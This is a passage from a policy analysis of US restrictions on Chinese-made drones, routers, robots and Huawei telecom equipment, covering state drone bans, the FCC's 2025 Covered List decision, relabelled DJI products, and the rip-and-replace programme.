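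Other complaints were about safety and reduced capability. Allen said a battery from an approved drone caught fire on the floor of a deputy's car while it was neither charging nor in use. A Collier County sergeant said her replacement drones could not fly safely at night because of their infrared cameras. Her office had previously sent drones to emergency calls in an average of 92 seconds. Palm Beach went from more than 100 drone missions a month to five after the January 2023 deadline. Allen said many of those missions were searches for missing children or people with dementia.

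These accounts describe the drones available in 2022 and early 2023. Skydio released the X10 later in 2023, so the failure counts do not cover it, though many Florida agencies have since bought it. Nobody seems to have collected comparable figures for the X10. That is a serious gap, because the loss of reliability could have been a temporary result of banning DJI before the American drones were ready.

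Police groups elsewhere now make the same complaint about federal policy. In December 2025, some argued that restricting DJI could itself endanger national security by grounding thousands of police and fire drones (Einhorn and Versprille 2025, *Police concerned about ban on Chinese-made drones*).

Supporters of the bans say agencies had years of notice, which is partly true in Florida. The governor signed the law in June 2021, and agencies had until July 2022 to file plans for phasing out their drones, according to a timeline from UF/IFAS, a University of Florida institute. But agencies got the list of permitted makers only a year before the deadline, the state then changed the rule, and the grants came after the drones were grounded. A department that prepared early would have bought the same models that officers complained about.

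Supporters also say that DJI's drones are cheap partly because the Chinese state subsidises the company, which makes the price comparison unfair. This is plausible, since the appeals court in DJI's case accepted the Pentagon's inference that the company receives state subsidies, though that doesn't establish how much of the price gap they explain. The argument is a good reason for Washington or a state to pay the difference, but it doesn't help a fire department that can afford only one new drone in place of four.

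### What Florida gained

Florida's officials never published evidence that the drones leaked data. At the hearing, Wright asked Pedro Allende, the secretary of the Department of Management Services, whether he had any proof he could share with the committee, and received none. A lieutenant from Orange County testified that his office kept its drone data off the internet and away from its secure network. Allende held up a leaflet from Skydio, which had hired lobbyists in Florida, and another senator accused him of "pimping for a vendor".

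Under the legislative deal that created the grants, Florida agencies would hand their drones to the Florida Center for Cybersecurity at the University of South Florida, which would study what risks, if any, they posed, according to Mower in the *Tampa Bay Times*. The 2024 terms limited the study to the first two working drones of each model and sent the rest for destruction. The centre's research director told a television station in November 2023 that the work would take eight months. DroneXL searched for the results two years later and found none. The centre's 2024–25 annual report does not include a drone study in its opening list of major initiatives. No state appears to have published an audit of its drone ban or a follow-up study of its effects.

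Most of the surrendered drones were not incinerated. Manson, in *Seized Chinese drones become shotgun targets for US special ops*, reported that Florida would give more than 500 of them to the military's Special Operations Command for target practice. Technicians first reprogrammed them so that they could not contact outside networks. This reprogramming does not prove, as DroneXL claims, that the police could have secured their drones the same way, because a target has to stay isolated only for a three-day exercise, while a police drone needs years of maintenance and security fixes. It does weaken any claim that the drones were too dangerous to have near sensitive sites under any conditions.

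Most police footage would be of little use to a foreign intelligence service. Kelly Brodbeck of Teledyne FLIR, an American company that sells a rival drone, told OFFICER Magazine that officers say they don't care if the Chinese government sees "some guy running down the street". They worry more that a defence lawyer could claim someone had altered the evidence. Some footage is more sensitive, including pictures of victims, views into homes, and flights near a port or a military base. The people shown have a claim to privacy whichever company holds the footage, and Florida's security standards probably protect them better than its country-of-origin rule does.

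By the earlier yardstick, Florida removed nearly all the banned drones from its agencies (a high r), but the share of Chinese spying that ran through them (a) was probably tiny. The ban is easier to justify as protection against sabotage, since one hostile update could ground most police drones during a disaster. But the roughly 500 drones Florida gave to the military were only about 2% of the national total, so the country remained almost as exposed.

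### North Dakota

North Dakota had a stronger security case. Prairie Public's *House passes bill to remove Chinese-made drones from the state drone fleet* (2025) reports that 307 of the state's 353 drones were Chinese. Mike Nathe, the Republican who sponsored the bill to replace them, said they flew over oil fields, missile sites and air bases. The state hosts part of the American nuclear missile force and borders Canada. Satellites can photograph the same places, but a drone inspecting a pipeline or a power station records close-up details of valves and damage that would help someone planning to attack it.

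The evidence of a leak was no better than Florida's. Nathe said federal officials had told him the Chinese drones carried devices for gathering and sending data, and that when he asked how many of the drones did, two people said all of them. He gave no test results, and the claim goes well beyond what published laboratory tests of DJI drones found.

His bill would have spent $15 million on new drones and pilot training, or about $49,000 for each Chinese drone. The House passed it 89 to 4, according to Minot Daily News' *State asked to move away from foreign drones, raises security concerns* (2025). Senator Kyle Davison objected that American drones cost twice as much, did less and were harder to buy, KFGO reported. The state's Matrice 30 drones had cost about $7,500 each, so at twice that price, replacing all the Chinese drones would cost about $4.6 million. The Senate voted 29 to 15 to remove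 the programme, as DroneXL (2025) reported, but the legislature later approved $9 million in another bill.

DJI's representative, Feldner (2025), had asked the legislature to replace the origin test with a requirement that drones be able to switch off data transmission and that an American company hold any stored data. Her amendment would have limited leaks at little cost, but it would have left the risk of sabotage and the dependence on a Chinese supplier in place. AUVSI (2025), the drone industry's trade association, wanted the bill extended to local police and other first responders, where the security case is weakest.

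A narrower rule could have barred Chinese drones from flying over the missile sites and energy installations but still allowed the universities' crop surveys. Even a complete ban on state use would not cover much of the drone traffic over the oil fields, because private businesses, including insurers and crop sprayers, also fly DJI drones.

It is unclear whether North Dakota has a ban. In Prairie Public's *State-owned drones to be replaced* (2025), Kyle Jefferson, an official helping to run the replacement programme, said agencies could opt in to the funding but were "not required" to replace any drones. North Dakota State University's *Ban on Use of DJI, Autel and Other Covered Foreign Drones* says state agencies must replace every noncompliant drone, whatever they use it for. If Jefferson is right, agencies that prefer their DJI drones can keep flying them, including over the state's missile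 fields.

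## The 2025 US ban on new foreign-made drones

Rules like Florida's bind only public agencies, so people there can still buy a DJI drone privately. On 22 December 2025, the federal government also restricted private buyers' choices when the FCC added every foreign-made drone to its Covered List, which meant that it would no longer approve new foreign models for sale. The decision grew out of a law about two Chinese companies.

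### From two companies to every foreign factory

Section 1709 of the defence law that Congress passed in December 2024 concerned only DJI and Autel. It gave the national security agencies a year to determine whether the two companies' equipment posed an unacceptable risk. The law required only a determination, though people often call the review a security audit. If no agency decided in time, the FCC had to list the equipment anyway, so an agency that wanted DJI on the list could get that result by doing nothing.

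No agency published an audit. On 21 December 2025, two days before the one-year period ended, the FCC received a "National Security Determination" from a group of officials the White House had convened. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) called this a departure from earlier practice and noted that the public does not know which agencies or officials took part. Section 1709 called for a determination by a national security agency. In its notice announcing the listing, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), the FCC accepted the group's document because several such agencies had agreed with it.

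The group declared drones from every foreign country an unacceptable risk, not just those from DJI and Autel, along with foreign-made "critical components" such as flight controllers, cameras, batteries and motors. The listing is still strictest for DJI and Autel. For other makers, it depends on where they build the drone, but for these two it covers all their communications and video equipment, including handheld cameras, and extends to partners that license their technology.

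The FCC published the listing the day after it received the determination and said the law gave it no discretion to refuse, so the commission did not weigh the evidence itself. *Tip of the Spear*, by the Holland & Knight lawyers Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), describes the mechanism as "brutally fast" and hard to undo in court. DJI sued in February 2026 to undo the listing, separately from its case against the Pentagon, and the suit was before the Ninth Circuit appeals court in July, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

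The officials offered little evidence about DJI's products. They cited executive orders, congressional hearings, press reports and government guidance, but no test of any drone. For the claim that foreign drones could leak data or be "disabled at will via software updates", they relied on published cybersecurity guidance, including the January 2024 warning from CISA, which described no actual case. They may also have had classified evidence.

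Much of the rest concerned hostile uses of drones. The officials described cartels smuggling fentanyl, Hamas's use of cheap drones in Gaza, and the danger to crowds at the 2026 World Cup. A ban on new foreign models does little to prevent these uses, because hostile operators can fly older models or American ones.

The officials openly wanted to build up American industry. They wrote that drones and their critical components "must be produced in the United States", partly to reduce attacks, surveillance and data theft. They also wanted American manufacturing to be "resilient and independent" so that it could meet wartime demand, and called this "a critical national security imperative". They concluded that the country therefore had to "cease the importation of all new foreign-manufactured" drones and critical components.

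### Why the older models stayed on sale

A new entry on the Covered List blocks new approvals but leaves existing ones in force, as Holland & Knight (2025) explained. Shops could therefore keep importing and selling any DJI drone that the FCC had approved before the listing.

The listing removed no drones, so r = 0 on the earlier yardstick. Exposure probably grew, because each sale of an older model added to the national fleet. DJI still accounted for more than half of US sales in July 2026, according to *US tentatively decides to ban imports of some military-grade drones* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.

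The listing could also have frozen the software on those drones. In *The 'Covered List'*, computer security researcher Nicholas Weaver (2026) objected that the FCC treats even a software update as a design change, so nobody could patch a listed device. That is the default rule, but the FCC has waived it for many updates to older foreign drones and routers. In May 2026 it widened the waivers and extended them to January 2029, according to Pillsbury. Without the waivers, owners' drones would have grown easier to hack over time. But the waivers also keep open the route for sabotage that the officials had warned about.

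The FCC does have a way to stop sales of older models. In October 2025 it gave itself the power to ban the import and marketing of equipment it had already approved. On 21 July 2026 it proposed to use this power against foreign-made drones that it called "military-grade". Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* lists the seven categories:

- drones that can fly in swarms
- drones designed to carry defence equipment
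- drones with heat cameras
- drones with LiDAR, which maps terrain with lasers
- drones that spray farm chemicals
- docking stations
- any drone weighing 55 pounds or more

Several of these features have ordinary civilian uses. The FCC acknowledged that heat cameras are standard on police drones and that farmers routinely use spray drones. The proposal would exempt federal government purchases and let owners keep flying the drones they already have. Camera drones without any of these features would stay on sale.

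The FCC's timing does not fit the urgency that officials cited. They justified the December listing partly by the need to protect the World Cup, but the FCC did not propose stopping sales of these older models until two days after the final. In June, when it stopped sales of older equipment from companies such as Huawei and Hikvision, it gave importers only ten days after formal publication, saying that a longer wait would encourage them to rush in shipments. Drone importers got more than a month's notice while the FCC collected comments.

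DroneXL (2026) reported that DJI urged its customers to object before the comment period closed on 2 September. In late October, the law firm Wiley's alert *Covered List Roundup* still described the FCC's permanent rules on older listed equipment as pending.

### The exemptions

The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security can exempt drones they consider safe, and the Pentagon began doing so within weeks. The two broadest exemptions were due to lapse on 1 January 2027, but on 21 July 2026 the FCC extended both by a year after a Pentagon determination.

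| Exempt products | Condition | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| Blue UAS drones and parts | The Pentagon has cleared them for government purchase | 1 January 2028 |
| "Domestic end products" | At least 65% of the value of the parts is American | 1 January 2028 |
| Products with a Conditional Approval | The maker follows an agreed plan to move production to the US | No fixed date |
| Toy drones | They stay within strict limits on what a toy can do | No fixed date |

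The toy exemption dates from June 2026. Shepardson (2026), in *US agency removes Chinese toy drones from import ban list*, reported that the Pentagon considered "unsophisticated, low-risk toys" harmless because they lacked the range, sensors and data storage of other drones. The same reasoning, based on what a product can do, could have exempted many cheap camera drones that record nothing sensitive, or at least led officials to set a limit on data collection for all drones.

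Conditional Approvals, by contrast, require a maker to promise to move its production to the United States. In an August notice, the FCC (2026) confirmed that the approval ends if the maker breaks that promise. Losing the approval would not make the drone any less secure. The condition makes sense as a way to reduce dependence on foreign factories, but it does not affect whether a drone leaks data.

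Weaver pointed out that if the Blue UAS exemption lapses in 2028, the FCC will treat foreign parts that the Pentagon has approved for its own use as a security risk in civilian drones.

### What American makers gained

The FCC reports that more than $4 billion has gone into American drone manufacturing and related industries since December 2025. Its July notice proposing action against nine companies (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology*, 2026) cites examples. Skydio committed $3.5 billion in April 2026 to expanding its US manufacturing. Zipline, which delivers goods by drone, raised $600 million in January. BRINC announced a new factory in Seattle for drones that respond to emergency calls.

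It is hard to tell how much of this the ban caused. Zipline announced its funding about four weeks after the listing, and investors had probably begun negotiating before it. Another of the FCC's examples, a Louisiana drone factory, dates from October 2025, before the listing. The government had also been promoting American drones in other ways since June 2025, when President Trump signed two executive orders, and the Pentagon was buying them. Some money came from local taxpayers, such as the $870,000 incentive deal that the city council in Denton, Texas, approved for a drone factory.

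Several of the companies do not compete with DJI either. Anduril builds combat drones, Echodyne makes radars, and Zipline and Flytrex deliver parcels. Skydio and BRINC compete with DJI for sales to police and fire departments, and the ban plausibly helped them. A surveyor or hobbyist who wants a small, cheap camera drone has gained little from these investments.

Funding and planned factories are also a poor guide to output. The number of American drones shipped since December 2025 and the prices buyers paid would show whether the ban is working. The FCC did not include these figures with its list of investments, and in July it was asking the public for data on the economic effects of its proposals and on whether approved drones could fill the gaps.

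The evidence on prices is mostly older or anecdotal. Weaver compared a $300 radio controller that meets US defence-purchasing rules with a $90 Chinese one of similar capability, but this is a single product, and the two use different radio protocols. American police drones already cost far more than DJI's before the listing. Since DJI can no longer introduce new models, its American rivals are under less pressure to lower their prices.

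The listing also makes it harder for American drone makers to get foreign parts. Mayer Brown warned that they would have to check their supply chains carefully. A company that assembles drones in Texas with a newly developed Japanese camera or a Korean battery may need an exemption, just as it would with Chinese parts.

### The Skydio sanctions

Dependence on Chinese parts had already disrupted one US drone maker. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, whose customers included Taiwan's fire service. The *Financial Times* reported that the sanctions cut Skydio off from its battery supplier. Skydio told customers that it would ration batteries to one per drone and did not expect new suppliers until spring 2025.

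With only one battery, a police department can't fly its drone while the battery charges. The damage was limited and temporary, because drones already in service kept flying and Skydio survived. But the sanctions hit a supplier that the Pentagon had chosen for its first list of approved drones, through one of the simplest parts in the aircraft, the battery.

This disruption is publicly documented, unlike the spying that officials fear from DJI drones, and it affected American drones. A ban on DJI would not have prevented it and could have made it worse, because more police departments would have depended on Skydio when the batteries ran short.

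The 2025 listing addresses this weakness by including batteries and motors among the critical components, which gives makers a reason to find American suppliers. But a drone counts as domestic and is exempt if 65% of the value of its parts is American, so a maker could still buy its batteries and motors from China if they cost little enough. The value of a part is a bad measure of dependence, since a drone needs its battery as much as its flight computer.

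Another problem is that drone motors need strong rare-earth magnets, most of which China makes. The officials' list of critical components includes motors but not the magnets inside them, so an American motor factory might comply with the rule and still have to stop production if China withheld magnets.

A rule aimed at reducing dependence on China would favour any supplier that Beijing does not control. When Skydio lost its battery supply, a factory in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would have replaced it as well as one in Ohio, and probably sooner. The listing treats batteries from those countries as the same risk as Chinese ones unless the Pentagon or Homeland Security grants an exemption.

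### DJI designs under other names

The ban on DJI's new models gives the company, and anyone who can buy its hardware, a reason to sell the same designs under different names. Relabelled products began to appear well before December 2025. Konrad Iturbe, a software developer and journalist, searched FCC approval records for signs of DJI's radio technology and published a list of what he called "DJI front companies", according to Techdirt's *Trump FCC Hilariously Bungles Chinese ‘Drone Ban’* (2026), quoting an investigation by The Verge.

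In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop sales of equipment from nine companies. It suspects eight of them of selling copies of products from a company named in Section 1709. The FCC's notice doesn't name that company, but the reports it cites identify it as DJI. The FCC's strongest evidence is that three of the companies, Lyno Dynamics, Spatial Hover and Skyhigh Tech, had sent it documents that still carried the branding or name of a Section 1709 company.

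Other evidence in the notice is weaker. The FCC relied on drone news sites, YouTube reviews, a Facebook comparison of two remote controllers and comments on Reddit, and reported no laboratory comparison of its own. It called its conclusions tentative and invited evidence against them. Engadget's *FCC plans to ban companies selling DJI products under other brands* quotes DJI's reply, which did not address the relabelling but said that concerns about the company's data security "have not been grounded in evidence".

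The ninth company, XAG, is different. It makes farm drones in Guangdong under its own name. When the FCC sent it questions, XAG asked for 60 more days to answer two of them, because Chinese export controls might forbid the answers and it needed a ruling from China's commerce ministry. The FCC replied that American law makes no such exception. The request concerned answers to a regulator, not customers' pictures, but it shows that a Chinese drone maker may need the Chinese government's permission to cooperate with American officials.

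The penalties are small. The FCC proposed fining each of the other eight companies $25,000 for ignoring its questions, about the price of two of the DJI drones that police departments commonly fly. It also suspended the codes that the companies need for new approvals.

In January and February 2026, after the listing, Odyssey Robot certified that it had designed and built its drone in California and that a company called eTak had assembled it in Texas. The Verge found that the California address was a shared office in Pasadena whose rules forbid manufacturing. eTak's facility refurbished and recycled electronics, and eTak told the FCC that it had never assembled anything for Odyssey. The test report Odyssey had filed with its application showed that the testing took place in Shenzhen.

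Iturbe reported the Odyssey drone on 5 June. The FCC revoked Odyssey's approvals 67 days later, on 11 August, after Odyssey failed to answer. This was the first time the agency had moved to revoke a drone company's approvals over false claims of American production. Other cases took much longer. DroneXL published Iturbe's findings about Fikaxo, one of the nine companies, in September 2025. The FCC wrote to Fikaxo only in May 2026 and suspended its code in July.

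In August 2024, a congressional committee accused Anzu Robotics, an American company that sells drones made in Malaysia, of being a front for a Chinese drone maker. Almost two years later, the FCC proposed to stop Anzu's sales, citing public reports that it had a licensing agreement with a company named in Section 1709. Anzu had answered the FCC's questions in a confidential filing.

These cases show a weakness in how the FCC enforces the list. Applicants certify that their own products are not on it, and the FCC seldom checks the documents behind an approval until somebody complains. Test reports can be unreliable too. In July 2026 the FCC moved against a Shenzhen laboratory after finding at least 40 reports with duplicated or falsified data. The laboratory, whose name appears on about 4,100 applications, admitted submitting falsified reports. The 40 reports covered phones, tablets and other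 products, so they are not direct evidence about drones.

The FCC described the nine companies' share of the market as very small because none of them appears in major industry rankings. However, its notice dates one of those rankings to August 2023, before most of the relabelled products appeared. Relabelling may well be minor for now, since buyers can still legally get older DJI models. It would become more attractive if the FCC banned those models, or as they became outdated.

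The security risk from a relabelled drone depends on who controls its software. Xtra, one of the nine, sells cameras whose companion software reportedly contains references to DJI, so DJI might still be able to send updates to them. A Reddit comment that the FCC quoted described Skyhigh's farm drone as DJI parts running Skyhigh's own software. If so, DJI would have less opportunity to disable the drone. Relabelling also removes a protection for buyers, because a power company that avoids DJI on its own security advice can do so only if it knows which drones are DJI's.

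### Routers and robots

In the seven months after the drone decision, the FCC listed three more kinds of foreign-made product. It added home routers on 23 March 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. On 28 July it added power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and "advanced robotic devices". As with drones, the FCC acted on determinations from an unnamed group of officials, left approved models on sale, and allowed individual makers to apply for exemptions. In *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), Wiley noted that the FCC had received the July determinations only a day before it acted.

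The robot entry covers much more than humanoid robots. Weaver wrote that it applies to almost any mobile robot weighing more than 4.4 pounds, including most robot vacuum cleaners. In some ways, the argument for caution is stronger for humanoid robots than for drones, because a humanoid robot can carry cameras and microphones inside a home or factory for years, and someone who took control of it could do physical damage. A robot vacuum cleaner can map a house but poses little physical danger to the people in it.

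The case for listing routers is stronger than the case for listing most drones, because routers stay connected and carry all of a household's internet traffic. But the rule is based on where a router is made, which has little to do with the main danger, outdated software. As Weaver noted, the listing bars new routers that American companies design and program if they are assembled abroad. It still allows American-made routers with badly written software.

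An exemption is now the main way to keep selling new models of these products, and applicants must commit to moving their manufacturing to the United States. Weaver cited SpaceX, which makes satellite receivers in Vietnam and obtained an exemption, as an example of how "friends of the administration" avoid the ban. Other companies have also obtained exemptions, so SpaceX's does not prove favouritism, but outsiders cannot easily check whether officials apply the same standard to everyone.

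In October 2026 the FCC also granted its first waiver for hardware changes to a robot it had approved before the listing, Wiley reported. So the FCC must now decide case by case which small changes to an approved product make it count as a new one.

### Trade protection or national security

Critics say the list is trade protection presented as security policy. Techdirt's *The Trump FCC’s Chinese Drone Ban* (2026) makes that charge in its headline, and the site also argued that the ban benefits the drone investments of the president's sons. DJI has also called the list protectionist, though it has the most to gain from a repeal. Weaver's criticism is harder to dismiss because he supported the ban on Huawei equipment in 5G networks and thought the original list of five Chinese companies was reasonable. But he also has an interest in the matter, since he runs a small company that develops cheap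 autonomous drones.

Weaver argued that most civilian flights reveal nothing of value, and he does not mind if Beijing sees him check his roof for leaves. Existing law already kept Chinese drones out of the military. If that was not enough, he wrote, the FCC could have limited the ban to sensitive uses such as public safety and critical infrastructure, as it did in its original entry for Hikvision cameras. He also thinks the ban will hurt the armed forces, because recruits learn to fly on cheap Chinese drones, which will gradually disappear from shops.

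Defenders reply that a country is insecure if it cannot build its own drones, whether or not foreign drones contain hidden functions. The officials behind the December determination pointed to Ukraine, where cheap commercial drones have done extensive damage. An army that needs many drones in a war cannot depend on factories in the country it might be fighting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed comments in March 2026 opposing a petition for the FCC to reconsider the listing. FDD defended the July additions and noted that makers can still get approval if they pass a security review.

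The Skydio sanctions support the view of the ban's defenders that dependence on Chinese suppliers is a real danger. A private company has little reason to pay more for batteries from safer suppliers when its competitors buy cheaper ones. A ban is one way to give every drone maker the same incentive.

This defence doesn't justify the breadth of the ban. If the aim is to have enough drones and parts in a war with China, factories in allied countries help achieve it. Excluding them raises costs for American makers and shrinks the supply of parts that could quickly replace Chinese ones. Government purchasing and subsidies could also build up an industry, and they would spread the cost among taxpayers, whereas the ban puts it on the police departments, farmers and small businesses that need new drones.

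The method also makes it hard to tell justified listings from unjustified ones. Unnamed officials assert a risk, the FCC must accept it, and a court can examine little beyond whether they followed the procedure. Weaver wants Congress to let affected companies challenge the reasons for a listing and to require the government to show probable cause in open court. That would be difficult where the evidence is secret, but the appeals court in DJI's Pentagon case has already allowed for a judge to read classified material privately. Judges could do the same in Covered List cases without forcing the government to publish its sources.

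## Removing Huawei equipment from US networks

A home router carries one household's traffic, while the equipment inside a phone company's network carries every customer's. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 also requires US carriers to be able to copy a customer's calls for investigators who have a court order, so the network has a built-in way to record a conversation without either caller noticing. Weaver backed the Huawei ban, but not the later ones, because he considered wiretapping equipment from a potentially hostile supplier a significant vulnerability.

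The supplier's engineers also often log in remotely to fix faults and install software. An intelligence service with that access could learn who called whom and where each phone was, even if an app encrypted the conversation. It could see whose calls the FBI was tapping, and so learn which of its own agents the FBI had discovered. It could also shut the network down. The share of an attacker's access that runs through the product (a) could be far higher for a phone network than for a police drone.

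### Allegations from abroad

The most specific public allegation is a December 2021 Bloomberg report that Australian intelligence had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. According to former officials, the code copied traffic on a carrier's network, sent it to China and deleted itself after a few days. Australian intelligence blamed Chinese agents among Huawei's technicians. The alleged attack closely resembles the one that Gilding's team in Canberra later imagined. Huawei denied the allegation, Bloomberg found no evidence that the company's senior managers knew, and no government has published the technical findings.

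In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that computers at the African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa had sent their contents to Shanghai every night for five years. Huawei had supplied much of the building's network equipment, but a Chinese state company built the whole complex, so Huawei's equipment was only one of several possible routes for the data. China called the story absurd, and Huawei denied that its equipment had leaked anything.

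A Dutch case is better documented, but it shows only that Huawei had access. In 2021 the newspaper de Volkskrant published findings from a confidential 2010 report that the carrier KPN had commissioned. According to the report, Huawei's staff could listen to calls on any KPN mobile number, including the prime minister's, and could see which numbers the police were tapping. KPN said it had never found that Huawei took customers' data.

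American officials have made a broader claim. In a February 2020 *Wall Street Journal* report, they said Huawei was able to use the access that carriers build for the police, but they gave no public example of the company doing so. Huawei denied this too, and later told CNN that it had "never been involved in any malicious cyber security incidents". SecureWorld (2022) summarised the report less cautiously, as saying that Huawei had secretly installed backdoors in systems around the world.

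Although none of these accounts would convince a court, together they make it likely that in at least one European network Huawei's staff had the access critics feared, and plausible that Chinese intelligence used such access in Australia.

### Towers near the missile fields

Large US carriers mostly avoided Huawei, partly because officials pressed them to, as the commerce secretary did with Sprint in 2010. Small rural carriers bought its equipment because it was cheap and reliable. One of them, Viaero, signed a contract in late 2011 to upgrade its network across five western states. A decade later it had Huawei equipment on all of its roughly 1,000 towers, according to Lillis's July 2022 CNN report, *FBI investigation determined Chinese-made Huawei equipment could disrupt US nuclear arsenal communications*.

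Some of those towers stand near nuclear missile silos. *U.S. probes China's Huawei over equipment near missile silos* (Alper, 2022) reported that Viaero's towers in western Nebraska are close to a missile field run from F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. Union Wireless, another carrier with Huawei equipment, covers silos near the same base. Towers around Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana also used Huawei technology, and one installation was a third of a mile from a silo, according to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2022).

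Huawei's prices first made the FBI suspicious. John Lenkart, a former senior agent, told CNN that investigators looked for deals that made no sense as investments and found Huawei selling at an apparent loss to carriers near military sites. That pattern would also fit a company buying market share with state support. The investigators then examined the equipment and, according to CNN's unnamed sources, concluded that it could capture and disrupt restricted military radio communications, including those of the command that controls the nuclear arsenal.

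Huawei replied that its equipment works only on frequencies the FCC allocates for commercial use. Eduardo Rojas, who runs a radio laboratory at a Florida university, told CNN that a device could pass the FCC's tests and later start listening to other frequencies when signaled. Proving that a device did this would require experts to take it apart down to its chips. The FBI has not published such an analysis, and Lillis could not establish whether any data had gone to Beijing. The War Zone's *Nuclear Experts Question Possible Effects Of Chinese Cell Towers* reported doubts about how much the towers could affect the missile force.

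Network equipment can be a security risk even without a hidden function, because any phone network collects location data. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now the agency's chairman, told Reuters that location data from ordinary phones could reveal troop movements and warn of a missile launch. A supplier with access to that data could learn a good deal about a military base.

Around 2014, Viaero also began streaming public footage of weather and traffic from cameras on its towers, which sometimes showed military convoys. CNN's sources said people in China were watching the streams and officials thought Chinese intelligence might be able to steer the cameras. Some of the cameras ran on Huawei networks, but because anyone could watch the streams, replacing the Huawei equipment would not have stopped people in China from seeing them. Taking the streams offline would have stopped this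 immediately.

Viaero's chief executive, Frank DiRico, said he had learned of the government's concerns from newspapers, and that nobody had told him to remove the equipment or briefed him on the risk. He also said that Viaero had taken over maintenance from Huawei soon after installation, which would have reduced Huawei's everyday access. It is hard to see why nobody warned DiRico if the FBI believed its own finding about nuclear communications.

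### Five years without enough money

The programme that became known as rip and replace took shape slowly:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | The FCC bars carriers from spending its subsidies on equipment from companies it considers a threat |
| June 2020 | The FCC makes its designations of Huawei and ZTE final |
| December 2020 | Congress provides $1.9 billion to replace the equipment |
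| July 2022 | The FCC tells carriers it can pay about 40% of their costs |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow another $3.08 billion |
| May 2025 | The new money starts to reach carriers, which have a year to finish |
| June 2026 | Carriers have certified 53 of 126 projects as finished |

Congress had relied on an estimate that was too low. According to TLP's *FCC Estimates $1.84 Billion Cost to Rip and Replace Huawei/ZTE Equipment* (2020), 52 subsidised carriers told the FCC that replacement would cost $1.837 billion. Congress then opened the programme to providers with up to 10 million customers, including any that the estimate had not covered. The FCC eventually approved costs of $4.98 billion, 2.7 times the first figure. The applications covered about 24,000 pieces of equipment, or roughly $208,000 each.

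The $1.9 billion was not enough to cover every carrier's costs. The FCC gave priority to carriers with up to two million customers and promised each of them roughly 39.5% of its approved costs, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury*. The FCC did not consider what the towers were near when it divided the money. The same sum might well have paid in full to replace the equipment on towers around the missile fields, where the FBI saw the greatest danger.

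Viaero, which has about 110,000 customers, could expect to be reimbursed for less than half of its costs, which DiRico called astronomical. The company had told Nebraska's regulator that it would not start removing equipment until the FCC's money was available. In October 2023 the FCC gave Viaero and other carriers more time to finish, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *FCC Grants Batch of Reimbursement Program Completion Deadline Extension Requests* (2023).

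Viaero's customers risked losing mobile service if the company ran out of money, because small carriers are the only providers in much of the region. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the FCC, warned Congress in 2024 that without full funding some carriers might shut down parts of their networks or leave the programme. The FCC has not published a figure for how much coverage people lost.

Lillis reported that nobody had removed any of the equipment by July 2022, almost three years after the FCC's order. Throughout that time, the towers near the silos kept running on equipment that the government had publicly called a threat. The order may have temporarily increased the danger, because Beijing learned which access it was going to lose and had years to use it first. Carriers also had little reason to spend money maintaining equipment they expected to scrap.

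The government had a faster way to get the equipment removed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in early 2021 that could have led to an order to remove it quickly or pay fines, but the investigation was still open in July 2022. Without funding, such an order would probably have closed some rural networks, so the practical choice was to pay early or leave the equipment in place.

### The count in 2026

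The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), sent to Congress on 15 June, contains the latest official figures. Carriers had certified that they had removed, replaced and disposed of all the banned equipment in 53 of the 126 projects, or 42%. The FCC had given most of the others extra time. The FCC did not say how many projects carriers had abandoned.

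Progress sped up after the money arrived, but it is unclear by how much. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 finished projects with 13 six months earlier. An earlier article on the same site, *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, describes those 13 as participants that had begun the closing paperwork. If that is right, the comparable figure for June is 22.

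A count of projects is also a poor measure of how much equipment carriers have removed, because some have a handful of sites and Viaero has a thousand. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims, only 30% of the total approved costs. Bills arrive after the work is done, so this share probably understates progress, but it also suggests that the larger projects were behind.

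Money was no longer the main obstacle. About 35% of the carriers that sent updates reported trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% were short of workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% were waiting for permits or site access. On 31 March 2026 the FCC had refused extra time to a Texas school district and a small carrier (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests*, 2026). In May it granted 26 extensions of up to six months and said it expected to grant no more, but it later granted four more. Another carrier, Copper Valley Wireless, had asked for four extra months, according to a September notice (FCC, 2026).

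One large company, Level 3 Communications, has a later deadline of May 2027. It received nothing from the first round of funding and less than 30% of its approved costs from the second.

The FCC depends on carriers to report honestly, and its checks have found some problems. Utah Broadband could not confirm that it had properly destroyed the equipment it removed and agreed to pay $11,000, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*. The FCC also proposed a $14,000 penalty against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors into two sites. Two cases don't suggest widespread cheating, but unaccounted-for equipment may have been resold.

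In September 2026 the FCC repaid the $3.08 billion loan with help from a radio-frequency auction that had raised $3.572 billion (FCC, 2026). Taxpayers may not obviously bear the cost, but the auction money could have been used for something else, so the programme will still cost the public nearly $5 billion if carriers claim everything they were promised.

### How Salt Typhoon got in

While rural carriers waited for their money, Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft's researchers named Salt Typhoon, entered the networks of much larger companies. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major American phone and internet companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The hackers targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. They also reached some of the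 systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Defense One (2025).

Chinese intelligence had reached the most sensitive part of the American phone system, which was the main fear about Huawei, even though most of the companies it entered had little or no Huawei equipment. Lumen is a partial exception because it owns Level 3, which had enough banned equipment to apply for the programme. Officials have not said that the hackers used that equipment.

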